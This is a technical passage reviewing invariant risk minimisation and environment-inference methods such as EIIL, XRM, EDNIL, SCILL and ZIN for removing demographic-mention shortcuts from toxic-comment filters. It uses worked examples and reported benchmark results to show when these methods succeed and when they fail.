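| Comment | ERM | IRMv1, very large λ | IRM's full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile wording and a mention | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hostile wording only | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Mention only | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The full condition removes the effect of the mention, but the mention has a larger effect under IRMv1 than under ERM. At a threshold of 0.5, all three filters flag the same comments. At a threshold of 0.3, the IRMv1 filter flags every comment that mentions the group but has no hostile wording, and the ERM filter flags none of them. On a new forum where a mention agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the average loss is 0.18 for the invariant filter, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1.

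This is because errors within a forum can cancel out. The IRMv1 filter is overconfident about some comments and underconfident about others, and these errors balance on both forums, so scaling all its predictions up or down would not help. Adding more training forums doesn't help if mentions are about as reliable there as on the first two, because the same filter's errors balance there too.

When the researchers trained neural networks on a version of this problem with coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM rather than worse. The problem is still relevant to safety filters, because an insult or threat is probably better evidence of harm than the mention of a group. In the usual demonstrations of IRM, the shortcut is the better evidence.

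Limited data can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, which could happen by chance in a finite sample. After the change, no useful predictor was exactly invariant, so the strict version of IRM gave every example the same score. IRMv1 still worked at moderate values of λ but abruptly became just as useless at large ones. The collapsed runs in the language-inference experiments may have had a similar cause.

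### How different the environments need to be

Recent theory makes the role of the environments more precise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the diversity of environments by how much the shortcut features differ between them. In a linear model with further assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment is:

n* ∝ k(d − k) ÷ (m · γ²)

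d is the number of features, k the number of stable features, m the number of environments and γ their diversity. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, while doubling the diversity cuts it to a quarter. A few very different forums can therefore be more useful for training a filter than many similar ones.

The number of environments still matters, because the formula holds only if the environments differ in every shortcut direction. If the relationship between mentions and abuse varies greatly across environments but the relationship between slang and abuse doesn't, γ can be large while the slang shortcut goes undetected. Covering every direction generally takes more environments than there are shortcut features, which agrees with the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

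Zhou and colleagues also argue that the stable features can be hard to find even when the data determine them. They construct problems, some with only two environments, that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate amount of data but only in exponential time. Any fast method that solved these problems would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. Because that assumption is unproven and the constructed problems are worst cases, the result doesn't show that removing demographic shortcuts from comments is hard in this sense. But IRM may fail on some data because no fast method exists, rather than because its penalty was badly chosen.

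Their experiments with images fit the theory only partly. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Low diversity: ERM | IRM | High diversity: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Birds on land or water | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

Both methods did better with high diversity, but IRM's advantage over ERM shrank on the two sets of photographs. In those sets, high diversity also meant a weaker shortcut overall, which helps any method. On coloured digits at low diversity, IRM beat ERM by seven points even though colour related to the label in the same way in every training environment, which left IRM nothing to detect. Some of that gain must have come from something other than invariance, perhaps from the penalty making the model less confident in general.

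This work gives developers a check they can run before using IRM. For each feature the filter has learned, they compute its correlation with the harm label in every environment, then subtract the lowest value from the highest. If the difference is typically small, data from new, more varied sources will probably help more than further data from similar ones. The check needs environments and harm labels but no group labels. It can't show whether a feature that varies is a demographic shortcut or a legitimate sign of abuse.

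### Why the results differ

The strength of the shortcut accounts for much of the disagreement. In the toxicity experiment, a mention multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by 16 in the first training environment and by 81 in the second. In CivilComments as a whole, a mention of Black people only about triples the odds. Using this weaker cue reduces ERM's training loss much less, so IRM has less to correct.

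The strength of the real signal matters just as much. The successful experiments usually weakened it, either with wrong labels or by pairing very similar professions. In the language-inference experiment with marker words, BERT could reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, while the marker was right only 80% of the time. ERM therefore used the sentences as well, and IRM beat it by only four points. A modern language model that understands most abuse is closer to this situation, except on ambiguous comments, where even good models may fall back on identity words.

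The tests also differed in how well the environments isolated the shortcut. Adragna et al. and Grunenwald et al. knew which cue they wanted to remove and built environments in which little else changed. Real forums also differ in their topics, users and amount of abuse. Some of these differences can make legitimate signs of abuse look unstable, and others hide the shortcut.

IRM is therefore most promising when ERM has been shown to rely on a single, well-defined cue, such as an identity word, whose link to abuse differs widely between sources. But someone who knows the cue that well can often correct for it directly, as Dixon and colleagues did by adding harmless sentences containing the affected words. IRM was attractive because it might remove shortcuts nobody had listed, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

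## How can environments be inferred from unlabelled data?

The usual approach is to train an ordinary classifier and split the training examples by whether it gets them right. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, it errs where the shortcut fails, so the split produces two environments in which the shortcut behaves in opposite ways. IRM can use this contrast to remove the shortcut. On coloured digits, this worked about as well as using the environments supplied with the data. The evidence on toxic comments is weaker, because the best-known result there didn't use the IRM penalty and the inferred environments merely separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

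### What a useful split looks like

Inferred environments don't have to match real forums or social groups. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, use two conditions from the work on ZIN, a method that relies on extra information about the examples:

H(y | stable features) = H(y | stable features, environment)

H(y | unstable features) > H(y | unstable features, environment)

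H is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label y remains. The first condition restates IRM's requirement. Under the second, knowing the environment gives extra information about the label when only the unstable features are known. For a safety filter, hostile wording should have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship between an identity mention and the label should vary. If there are several shortcuts, the theory of Zhou and colleagues requires the differences between environments to expose all of them.

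Real sources of data can fail the second condition. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give the example of two collections of cat and dog photographs. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The collections differ only in which photographer's signature usually goes with which animal. IRM would discard the signature but keep the background, because the background is equally reliable in both. Splitting each collection into its typical 90% and untypical 10% would show that the background is unreliable too. Environment inference can therefore help even a developer who knows which forum each comment came from.

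### Searching for the worst split

IRMv1 takes the environments as fixed and changes the classifier to make the penalty small. The method of Creager and colleagues, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), first does the reverse. It keeps a classifier fixed and looks for the environments that make the penalty as large as possible:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
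2. Give each example i a random probability qᵢ of belonging to environment 1. Its probability of belonging to environment 2 is 1 − qᵢ.
3. Adjust these probabilities in small steps to increase the penalty.
4. Assign each example to an environment at random, using its final probability.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, with IRMv1 or another method that needs environments.

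The quantity to maximise in step 3 is:

maximise over q: Σₑ | gradient of R̃ₑ(w·Φ̃) with respect to w, at w = 1 |

where R̃ₑ(w·Φ̃) = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Φ̃ is the frozen reference model, qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e, and n is the number of examples. Probabilities are necessary because a gradient method can't improve all-or-nothing assignments in small steps. On coloured digits, the search for environments took 10,000 steps. For a large network trained on bird photographs, the search increased total training time by only 0.4%. Creager and his co-authors also tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the new model, but found no benefit.

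For a yes-or-no filter, one can work out the split without a search. Each comment contributes (score − y) × logit to the gradient. With a threshold of 0.5, this contribution is negative if the filter classifies the comment correctly, because more confidence would have lowered the loss, and positive if the filter is wrong. Contributions with opposite signs cancel if they are in the same environment, so the total is largest when one environment contains all the correct cases and the other all the errors.

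### The binning shortcut

Creager and colleagues get the same split in a different way. They sort the examples into bins by the reference model's score, then put the harmful comments from each bin in one environment and the harmless ones in the other. At any given score, every comment in the first environment is therefore harmful and every comment in the second is harmless, which is the greatest possible violation of IRM's condition.

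When a reference model is very confident, its scores fall into only two bins, one near 1 and one near 0. Its correct cases are the harmful comments in the high bin and the harmless comments in the low bin, and the rest are errors. A developer can put all the correct cases in one environment and all the errors in the other. This split doesn't require bins, since the developer can get it by checking whether the model classified each comment correctly.

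This pairing doesn't follow from the binning argument. Putting the harmful comments from both bins in one environment violates IRM's condition just as strongly within each bin, but each environment then contains only one label, which makes the environments as unsuitable for IRM as the *WILDS* environments described earlier.

### Ten thousand comments

Suppose a developer has 5,000 comments from each forum in the two-forum example but no record of which forum each came from. The ERM filter's yes-or-no decisions follow the identity mention, which agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled comments. The filter's errors split the data as follows.

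| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Mention agrees with the label | 8,500 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hostile wording agrees with the label | 6,375 (75%) | 1,125 (75%) |

The smaller part consists of 750 harmless comments that mention the group, which the filter wrongly flags, and 750 harmful comments that don't mention it, which the filter misses. Of these comments, 1,000 come from forum 1 and 500 from forum 2, so the algorithm hasn't split the comments by forum.

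This split is better than the forums for learning to ignore the mention. Among comments that mention the group, the share that is harmful differs by 10 percentage points between the forums and by 100 between the inferred parts. The sum of the squared gradients for a filter that uses only the mention rises about 150-fold, from 0.0150 to about 2.24. The wording filter still has a gradient of zero in both parts, so an invariant learner drops the mention and keeps the wording.

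IRMv1 also gives the two parts equal weight, although one is much smaller. With this weighting, the mention predicts correctly exactly half the time, so it has no predictive value. In this example, the new model would therefore ignore the mention even without the penalty (λ = 0).

The split would be the same if the mention agreed with the label 85% of the time on both forums, even though IRM couldn't then detect the shortcut using the forums as environments.

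### How well EIIL did

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on images, census records and comments. The last column of the table gives the method they used to train the new model.

| Data and measure | ERM | EIIL | Supplied environments or group labels | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% | IRMv1 |
| Income, shortcut reversed | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported | IRMv1 |
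| Birds on land or water, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% | Group DRO |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% | Group DRO |

The coloured digits have the same agreement rates as the two-forum example, so a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. EIIL's lead of 2.9 points over IRM with the supplied environments is about the size of the variation between runs. The test also suits EIIL, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the reference model learns the shortcut.

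The income test is the closest to a demographic shortcut. The researchers resampled census records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women had a high income in the training data, and reversed the proportions in the test data. EIIL was far more accurate than ERM, even though it had no information about which features were sensitive. But the researchers chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the test data, and few real shortcuts are this strong.

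On CivilComments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%. This result is not evidence for or against the IRM penalty, because the final training used Group DRO. It also required group labels, since Creager and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The paper's appendix describes a more serious problem. The researchers tried several reference models and kept the one that led to the best validation result. That model gave every comment the same label, so it was wrong on all the comments with the other label, and the inferred environments were the toxic comments and the harmless comments. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure amounted to Group DRO with the toxicity labels as environments. The gain is therefore not evidence that EIIL found hidden groups or a demographic shortcut. It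 is consistent with the *WILDS* result that balancing toxic and harmless comments alone gave 69.2%.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), Creager writes that EIIL offers no "free lunch". It replaces human knowledge of the environments with the assumption that the reference model fails in the relevant way.

### Two classifiers that copy each other's mistakes

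A reference model that trains for too long can memorise the exceptions to its shortcut. It then makes few errors on the training data, and those errors no longer show where the shortcut fails. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on the bird photographs, earlier inference methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy if the reference model stopped training at exactly the right moment, and 68% otherwise. Finding that moment usually requires validation data with group labels, which the developer lacks.

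Their alternative, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one classifier on each. Every example is then new to one of the two "twins".
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the twin that doesn't train on it. If that twin confidently predicts another label, replace the label with its prediction at random, with a probability that rises with its confidence.
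3. Repeat the training with different settings and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Return to the original labels. Put every example that either twin gets wrong in one environment and all the others in the second.

With two labels, the probability of a change in step 2 is:

2 × (the twin's confidence in its prediction) − 1

A twin with 50% confidence never changes a label, and one with 90% confidence does so 80% of the time. If the twins behaved like the two-cue ERM filter in the two-forum example, a harmless comment with a mention but no hostile wording would score 0.65, so its label would change to "harmful" with a probability of about 30%. If the comment also had hostile wording, it would score 0.94 and the probability would be about 88%.

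Every change makes a label agree with the mention, so one round would raise the mention's agreement with the labels from 85% to about 92%. The twins would then rely on the mention even more and change more labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". The effect is deliberate, because the twins are meant to use the shortcut as much as possible so that their mistakes reveal where it fails.

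XRM can also assign environments to the validation data, so the developer can choose the final model's settings by its accuracy on inferred groups. Each combination of label and inferred environment is one group. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments for four ways of training the final model. In the ERM row, the groups were used only to choose the settings.

| Final training | Toxicity labels only | Human group labels | XRM groups |
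|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.2% | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Giving small groups more weight | 67.2% | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| Discarding data from large groups | 65.4% | 71.1% | 44.6% |

With Group DRO, XRM recovered most of the benefit of human labels. This is better evidence than EIIL's result on the same data, because XRM beat the toxicity labels and needed no group labels for choosing its settings. But the inferred groups made results much worse when the final training discarded data to equalise group sizes.

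ERM did as well as any other method when settings were chosen using human group labels, so on this benchmark the choice of settings can matter as much as the training method. ERM's 67.2% is well above the 61.6% that Creager and colleagues measured, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

Pezeshki and colleagues didn't combine XRM with the IRM penalty, but they did test it with Group DRO on coloured digits. Group DRO scored 10.1% with the supplied environments and 69.7% with XRM's. With the supplied ones, it keeps colour as a cue, just as it keeps the mention when the two forums are its groups. XRM separates the digits whose colour is misleading, so Group DRO has to classify them correctly.

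A more recent method, *ProME* (2026), uses a briefly trained reference model to measure how well each example fits its label. It then splits the data at the median of this measure and applies the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties together.

### Inferring and training in a loop

EIIL and XRM settle the environments before the final training begins. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* instead alternates between the two tasks, since each can help the other. Better environments make it easier to tell stable features from unstable ones, and knowing the unstable features makes it easier to find environments in which they behave differently. One round has three steps:

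1. Group the examples into clusters, each with its own formula for predicting the label from the features currently considered unstable. Assign each example to a cluster with a probability that depends on how well the cluster's formula fits it, and refit the formulas. In the first round, all features count as unstable.
2. Treat the clusters as environments and train a predictor across them. Give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and use a penalty to lower the weight of features whose relation to the label varies.
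3. Pass the features with low weights back to step 1.

Clustering might separate comments where a mention of a demographic group accompanies abuse from those where it doesn't. Leaving hostile wording out of the clustering would make this contrast clearer, because that wording predicts harm equally well in both clusters.

Liu and colleagues tested the loop on simulated data in which 5% of the examples reversed the shortcut. The highest error in any test environment was 0.608 with ERM, 0.613 with EIIL and 0.472 with IRM when it was given the true environments. With their method, it was 0.577 after one round and 0.465 after the full loop, so most of the improvement came from repeating the rounds.

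This version needs data in which each feature, such as age or occupation, has its own column. A language model's description of a comment has no separate column for "mentions a minority". *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the idea to neural networks with a mathematical approximation of how they learn, but this takes a lot of computation. When Huang and colleagues compared it with other methods on coloured digits, they trained it on 5,000 of the 50,000 images, and its accuracy varied widely between runs.

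Their own method, EDNIL, applies a similar loop to ordinary neural networks. One network infers the environments. It has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, one for each environment. Every head predicts the label, and an example is most likely to belong to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

P(environment e | x, y) = exp(−lossₑ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(−lossₖ/τ)

Here lossₑ is the loss of head e on the example, the sum runs over all heads k, and τ controls how sharply the network separates the environments. Training this network combines three aims:

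- Each example should clearly belong to one environment, which pushes the heads to learn different relations between features and labels.
- The environment should not reveal the label.
- The current invariant model should have the same average loss in every environment, so that the environments don't differ in features it already treats as stable.

A second network trains on these environments with IRMv1, and the two take turns. Only the second is needed once training ends.

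The second aim prevents what happened in EIIL's CivilComments experiment, where the environments were the labels. On a version of the income data, EDNIL was 77.5% accurate when the shortcut was reversed. Without the second aim, the environments collapsed into the labels and accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. Without the third aim, accuracy was 72.5%.

Huang and colleagues chose all settings using data similar to the training data, without group labels. The table gives accuracy in the hardest test condition. For the last column, they trained IRM on ideal environments, which they built using their knowledge of the shortcut.

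| Data | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Income | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Birds on land or water | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL matched or nearly matched the ideal environments on digits and income. EIIL did worse than ERM on the bird photographs. It had gained 18 points in its original test, but there the researchers used settings that others had chosen using group labels.

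The sentence pairs are the only text data in the comparison. Dranker and colleagues studied the same task and the same naturally occurring shortcut. EDNIL gained 1.9 points over ERM, and even ideal environments gained only 4.3. Better inference could therefore have added little, because IRM itself did little to remove the shortcut. Huang and colleagues didn't test EDNIL on toxic comments.

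## What fails when the environments are inferred?

Environment inference can remove the wrong cue. Texts and labels alone aren't enough to identify which cue is stable, so every method needs an assumption, usually that the reference model has learned the shortcut. If the reference model has learned to recognise abuse instead, the procedure can train the new filter to ignore abuse and use the shortcut. Even with a suitable reference model, a split into two environments can miss a second shortcut, and wrong labels can make the real signal look unstable. Side information such as the time of posting can replace the assumption about the reference model, but it must meet conditions that are hard to check.

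### One dataset, two explanations

In the two-forum example, hostile wording is the stable cue and the identity mention is the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same pooled data can also arise with the two cues' roles swapped. Its cues were the shape and colour of digits, but the numbers match the 10,000 comments in the previous section. In the last two columns, the first number is for forum 1 and the second for forum 2.

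| Cues that agree with the label | All comments | If the wording is stable | If the mention is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 (63.75%) | 3,000 + 3,375 | 3,400 + 2,975 |
| Wording only | 1,125 (11.25%) | 750 + 375 | 600 + 525 |
| Mention only | 2,125 (21.25%) | 1,000 + 1,125 | 850 + 1,275 |
| Neither | 375 (3.75%) | 250 + 125 | 150 + 225 |

If the wording is stable, it agrees with the label 75% of the time on both forums, while the mention agrees 80% of the time on one and 90% on the other. If the mention is stable, it agrees 85% of the time on both, while the wording agrees 80% of the time on one and 70% on the other. A developer who knows which forum each comment came from can tell these cases apart. Without that knowledge, the developer sees only the "All comments" column, which is the same in both cases. Any algorithm will therefore learn the same filter in both cases, and in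 at least one of them the filter will rely on an unstable cue or omit a stable one.

Lin and colleagues proved that this problem arises whenever the shortcut is related to the label. The reason is that one can break down the probability of any combination in two ways:

P(wording, mention, label) = P(wording) × P(label | wording) × P(mention | label, wording)

P(wording, mention, label) = P(mention) × P(label | mention) × P(wording | label, mention)

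The first line fits a world where the wording determines the chance of harm, and the second fits one where the mention does. Both worlds produce identical data, so collecting more comments doesn't help distinguish them.

One test of this used two sets of coloured digits. In both, colour agreed with the training labels 85% of the time and shape 75%. Shape was the stable cue in one set and colour in the other, and the test data reversed the unstable cue's relationship with the label.

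| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with supplied environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a simple first model gets wrong. Only IRM with supplied environments did well on both sets. EIIL's result on the second set follows from its reference model, which presumably learned colour on both sets because colour was the better predictor. The inferred environments then made colour look unstable, so the final model relied on shape instead.

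Discarding the mention may be the right choice for a safety filter in both cases, because a developer who wants equal false positive rates may want to remove it even if it is a stable cue. An algorithm can't work out this preference from the data. EIIL discards whichever cue its reference model relies on, which could also be hostile wording.

### When the reference model recognises abuse

Suppose the reference model for the 10,000 comments relies on hostile wording, perhaps because it is a pretrained language model that can already recognise insults. Its errors would then split the data differently.

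| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Hostile wording agrees with the label | 7,500 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mention agrees with the label | 6,375 (85%) | 2,125 (85%) |

An invariant learner ignores a comment's wording and relies on whether it mentions the group. The reference model flagged 25% of harmless comments, whether or not they mentioned the group. The new filter flags every harmless comment that mentions the group and none of the others. Inferring the environments has therefore added a demographic shortcut to a filter that didn't have one. More comments wouldn't prevent this. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, no amount of data can identify the stable features if the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

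Creager and colleagues found the same failure when they tested their own method. They varied the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits, which changes how well shape predicts the label but not how well colour does. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, shape was the better predictor, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When the researchers replaced the reference model with one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failure came from the reference model.

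Their theory guarantees the most informative environments only if the reference model uses nothing but the shortcut. A model that also uses other cues can still be good enough, as it was for the bird photographs. A partly trained reference model worked better there, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour first. An identity word may be similarly easy to learn, but a pretrained language model also recognises many insults from the start.

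Environment inference is most dangerous when ordinary training already works well, as it may for a modern filter that recognises most abuse. XRM has the same weakness, because its label changes reinforce whichever cue the twin classifiers already rely on.

### Two requirements for the split

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two requirements for inferred environments, assuming that the shortcut features are independent of the stable ones among texts with the same label.

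The first requirement, falsity exposure, concerns any quantity h that one can compute from the shortcut features alone:

if P(y | h, e₁) = P(y | h, e₂) for all environments e₁ and e₂, then P(y | h) = P(y)

Any part of a shortcut that helps predict harm must do so better in some environments than in others. Otherwise, according to their theorem, the best invariant filter uses that part together with the stable features, and fails when the part's relation to harm changes. Splitting the data with a reference model that relies on wording violates this requirement, because the mention of a demographic group agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments.

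The other requirement, label balance, is that the ratio of harmful to harmless texts be the same in every environment:

P(harmful | e₁) ÷ P(harmless | e₁) = P(harmful | e₂) ÷ P(harmless | e₂)

If this fails, a filter that satisfies IRM's condition can't also have scores that are independent of the shortcut among texts with the same label. When the shortcut is a mention of a group, this independence is separation, the fairness criterion that equalises false positive rates. The theorem covers environments that depend only on the shortcut and the label, as they do when the reference model uses only the shortcut.

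The coloured digits satisfy both requirements, which helps explain EIIL's good results on them, but real data may not satisfy both. On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of EIIL's two environments and 0.17 in the other.

A toxicity filter could have a similar imbalance. At the *WILDS* error rates given earlier, about 30% of the misclassified comments about Christians would be toxic, compared with 7% of the correctly classified ones. Huang and colleagues designed a term in EDNIL to guard against this by stopping the environment from revealing the label.

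### Several shortcuts at once

A split into two parts can satisfy label balance and still miss a shortcut. Chen and colleagues proved this for two shortcuts of different strengths that are independent among texts with the same label. Suppose a dialect feature agrees with the label in 70% of the 10,000 comments, and the reference model uses both the mention and the dialect. When the two cues conflict, the model follows the mention because it is more reliable. The model's errors again split the comments into 8,500 where the mention is always right and 1,500 where it is always wrong. But the dialect feature agrees with the label 70% of the time in both parts, so the split doesn't expose it as a shortcut.

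The invariant filter therefore ignores the mention but still uses the dialect. A comment without hostile wording scores 0.44 if it is in the dialect and 0.13 if it isn't. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would flag every harmless comment in the dialect.

The same thing can happen with several identities. A split by errors exposes only cues that change the reference model's decisions. If the word "gay" often pushes harmless comments over the threshold but "Muslim" only raises their scores a little, the split will expose the first cue much more than the second. Two environments also meet Zhou and colleagues' condition for covering every shortcut only if there is just one shortcut.

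Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, creates more environments and then balances the labels:

1. Put all examples in one group and compute the reference model's score for each.
2. Test whether harmful and harmless examples in the group have clearly different scores. If they do, split the group at its median score.
3. Repeat until no group needs splitting.
4. Weight the examples so that every group has the same proportion of harmful ones.
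5. Train a new model with an invariance penalty across the groups.

When the reference model uses only the mention and dialect as cues, an ideal version of this procedure would form four groups, one for each combination of the two. Neither cue varies within a group, so neither can help separate harmful comments from harmless ones there. Once the labels are balanced, hostile wording is equally reliable in all four groups, and the new filter relies on it alone.

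The researchers tested SCILL on digits with two shortcuts. The digit's colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the position of a black patch agreed with it 70% of the time. They also trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap no longer predicts the label. The table gives test accuracy with the IRMv1 penalty.

| Data and choice of settings | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
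|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, without test-like data | 50.6% | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| Digits, with test-like data | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| Sentence pairs, without test-like data | 64.9% | 65.4% | 69.8% |
| Sentence pairs, with test-like data | 64.9% | 66.4% | 68.7% |

A filter that used only the digit's shape would reach 75%. Both parts of the method mattered. Without label balancing, SCILL fell back to 50.9% on the digits, and balancing the labels in EIIL's two environments didn't improve on ERM for the sentence pairs.

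The gain on real text is less impressive than it looks. The reference model for the sentence pairs used handmade features such as word overlap, so the researchers already knew the shortcut. Two earlier methods that used the same reference model without environments reached 69.1% and 69.2%, about the same as SCILL. The proof that SCILL works also assumes a reference model that depends only on shortcuts. If the model has also learned hostile wording, grouping comments by its score hides part of the real signal.

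### What time or source can add

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids the reference model. It uses side information, Z, such as the time or place at which somebody recorded the data. An algorithm may group the examples only according to Z, and it searches for the grouping that makes the current filter look least invariant:

minimise over Φ and w, maximise over ρ and w₁, …, w_K: R(w∘Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)]

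Here ρ is the rule that assigns examples to K environments using Z. R is the average loss on all the data, Rₖ is the part of that loss from environment k, and wₖ is a classifier trained for that environment alone. The term in square brackets measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if it had its own classifier. If the loss would not fall, the shared classifier w is already optimal there. In practice, the researchers replaced this term with squared gradients, as in IRMv1.

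Z has to meet stricter versions of the two entropy conditions in the previous section. First, once the stable features are known, no grouping based on Z must add information about the label. Second, for every shortcut, at least one grouping must change how that shortcut relates to the label. Under some further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find exactly the stable features. They are also necessary, because ZIN discards some of the real signal if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails.

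The first condition also explains a weakness of EIIL. Because EIIL assigns each example to an environment individually and can use its label, it could put all the harmful comments in one environment. The environment would then reveal the label completely.

Lin and colleagues first tested ZIN on simulated data in which the shortcut was 99.9% reliable in the first half of a period and less reliable in the second. They gave ZIN only the time of each example. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

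| Stable cue reliable | Shortcut reliable, on average | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

In every row, ZIN came close to IRM given the true periods. EIIL did worse than ERM only in the first row, where the stable cue was more reliable than the shortcut. This agrees with Creager and colleagues' noise study.

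ZIN's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of side information. In another simulation, the shortcut varied along one spatial coordinate but not the other. ZIN's lowest accuracy was 77.2% when it used the first coordinate and 16.8%, about the same as ERM, when it used the second. With the features and labels themselves as side information, its lowest accuracy was 58.9%.

The results on real data were also mixed. On portraits where gender was a shortcut for predicting a smile, ZIN's lowest accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation as side information, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven. In classifying land types from satellite data, ZIN did better with location as side information than with climate (66.1% against 62.5%), which the researchers attribute to climate itself helping to predict land type. EIIL reached 64.8% on this task.

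Lin and colleagues didn't test ZIN on comments, but their conditions suggest which metadata a moderation system could use.

| Metadata | Could a shortcut vary with it? | Does it reveal harm beyond what the text shows? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of posting | Yes, for instance around news events | Probably little, if slang and labelling rules stay the same |
| Forum or article topic | Yes | Sometimes, as an insult may be a joke on one forum and abuse on another |
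| Rater or version of the guidelines | Yes, if raters treat a group differently | Yes, because it directly affects the label |
| User reports and removals | Possibly | Yes, because harm causes them |
| Author's past violations | Possibly | Probably |

Time of posting looks most suitable, and the forum may also work if its members use words much as people do elsewhere. User reports violate the first condition, although platforms already have them. Lin and colleagues also advise against using demographic, private or sensitive information for this purpose.

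Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, object that nobody can verify ZIN's conditions without further assumptions. They study graphs, such as the structures of molecules, and instead assume that the shortcut is either consistently more reliable than the stable cue or consistently less reliable. This excludes symmetrical cases, such as when the stable cue is right 80% of the time on both forums and the shortcut is right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other. Both are then right 80% of the time overall, and swapping them changes nothing.

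The paper states that this assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But both explanations of the 10,000 comments satisfy the assumption, because under either one the mention is more reliable than the wording on both forums. A developer would also need to know whether the shortcut is the stronger or the weaker cue.

Groups can also be inferred by comparing two datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) uses comparison data in which the shortcut has a different relation to the label. The contrast helps train a classifier to recognise the shortcut, and the classifier's predictions define the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as 72.5% for this method and 58.6%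 for ERM. But it also lists the method among those that use human group labels in the validation data, so the result doesn't show how well the method works without them.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous comments

Mislabelled comments end up among the reference model's errors, along with the comments that reveal the shortcut. Suppose raters mislabel a random 10% of the 10,000 comments, and the reference model classifies comments by whether they mention a demographic group.

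| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| Mislabelled comments | 150 (2%) | 850 (39%) |
| Hostile wording agrees with the recorded label | 74% | 56% |

Before the labelling errors, hostile wording agreed with the label 75% of the time in both parts. With the errors, this relationship looks unstable, so the invariance penalty discourages use of the real signal as well as the shortcut. The wrong labels in the coloured digits don't have this effect, because the researchers chose each digit's colour after changing its label. Good results on those digits therefore don't show that environment inference works when raters are careless.

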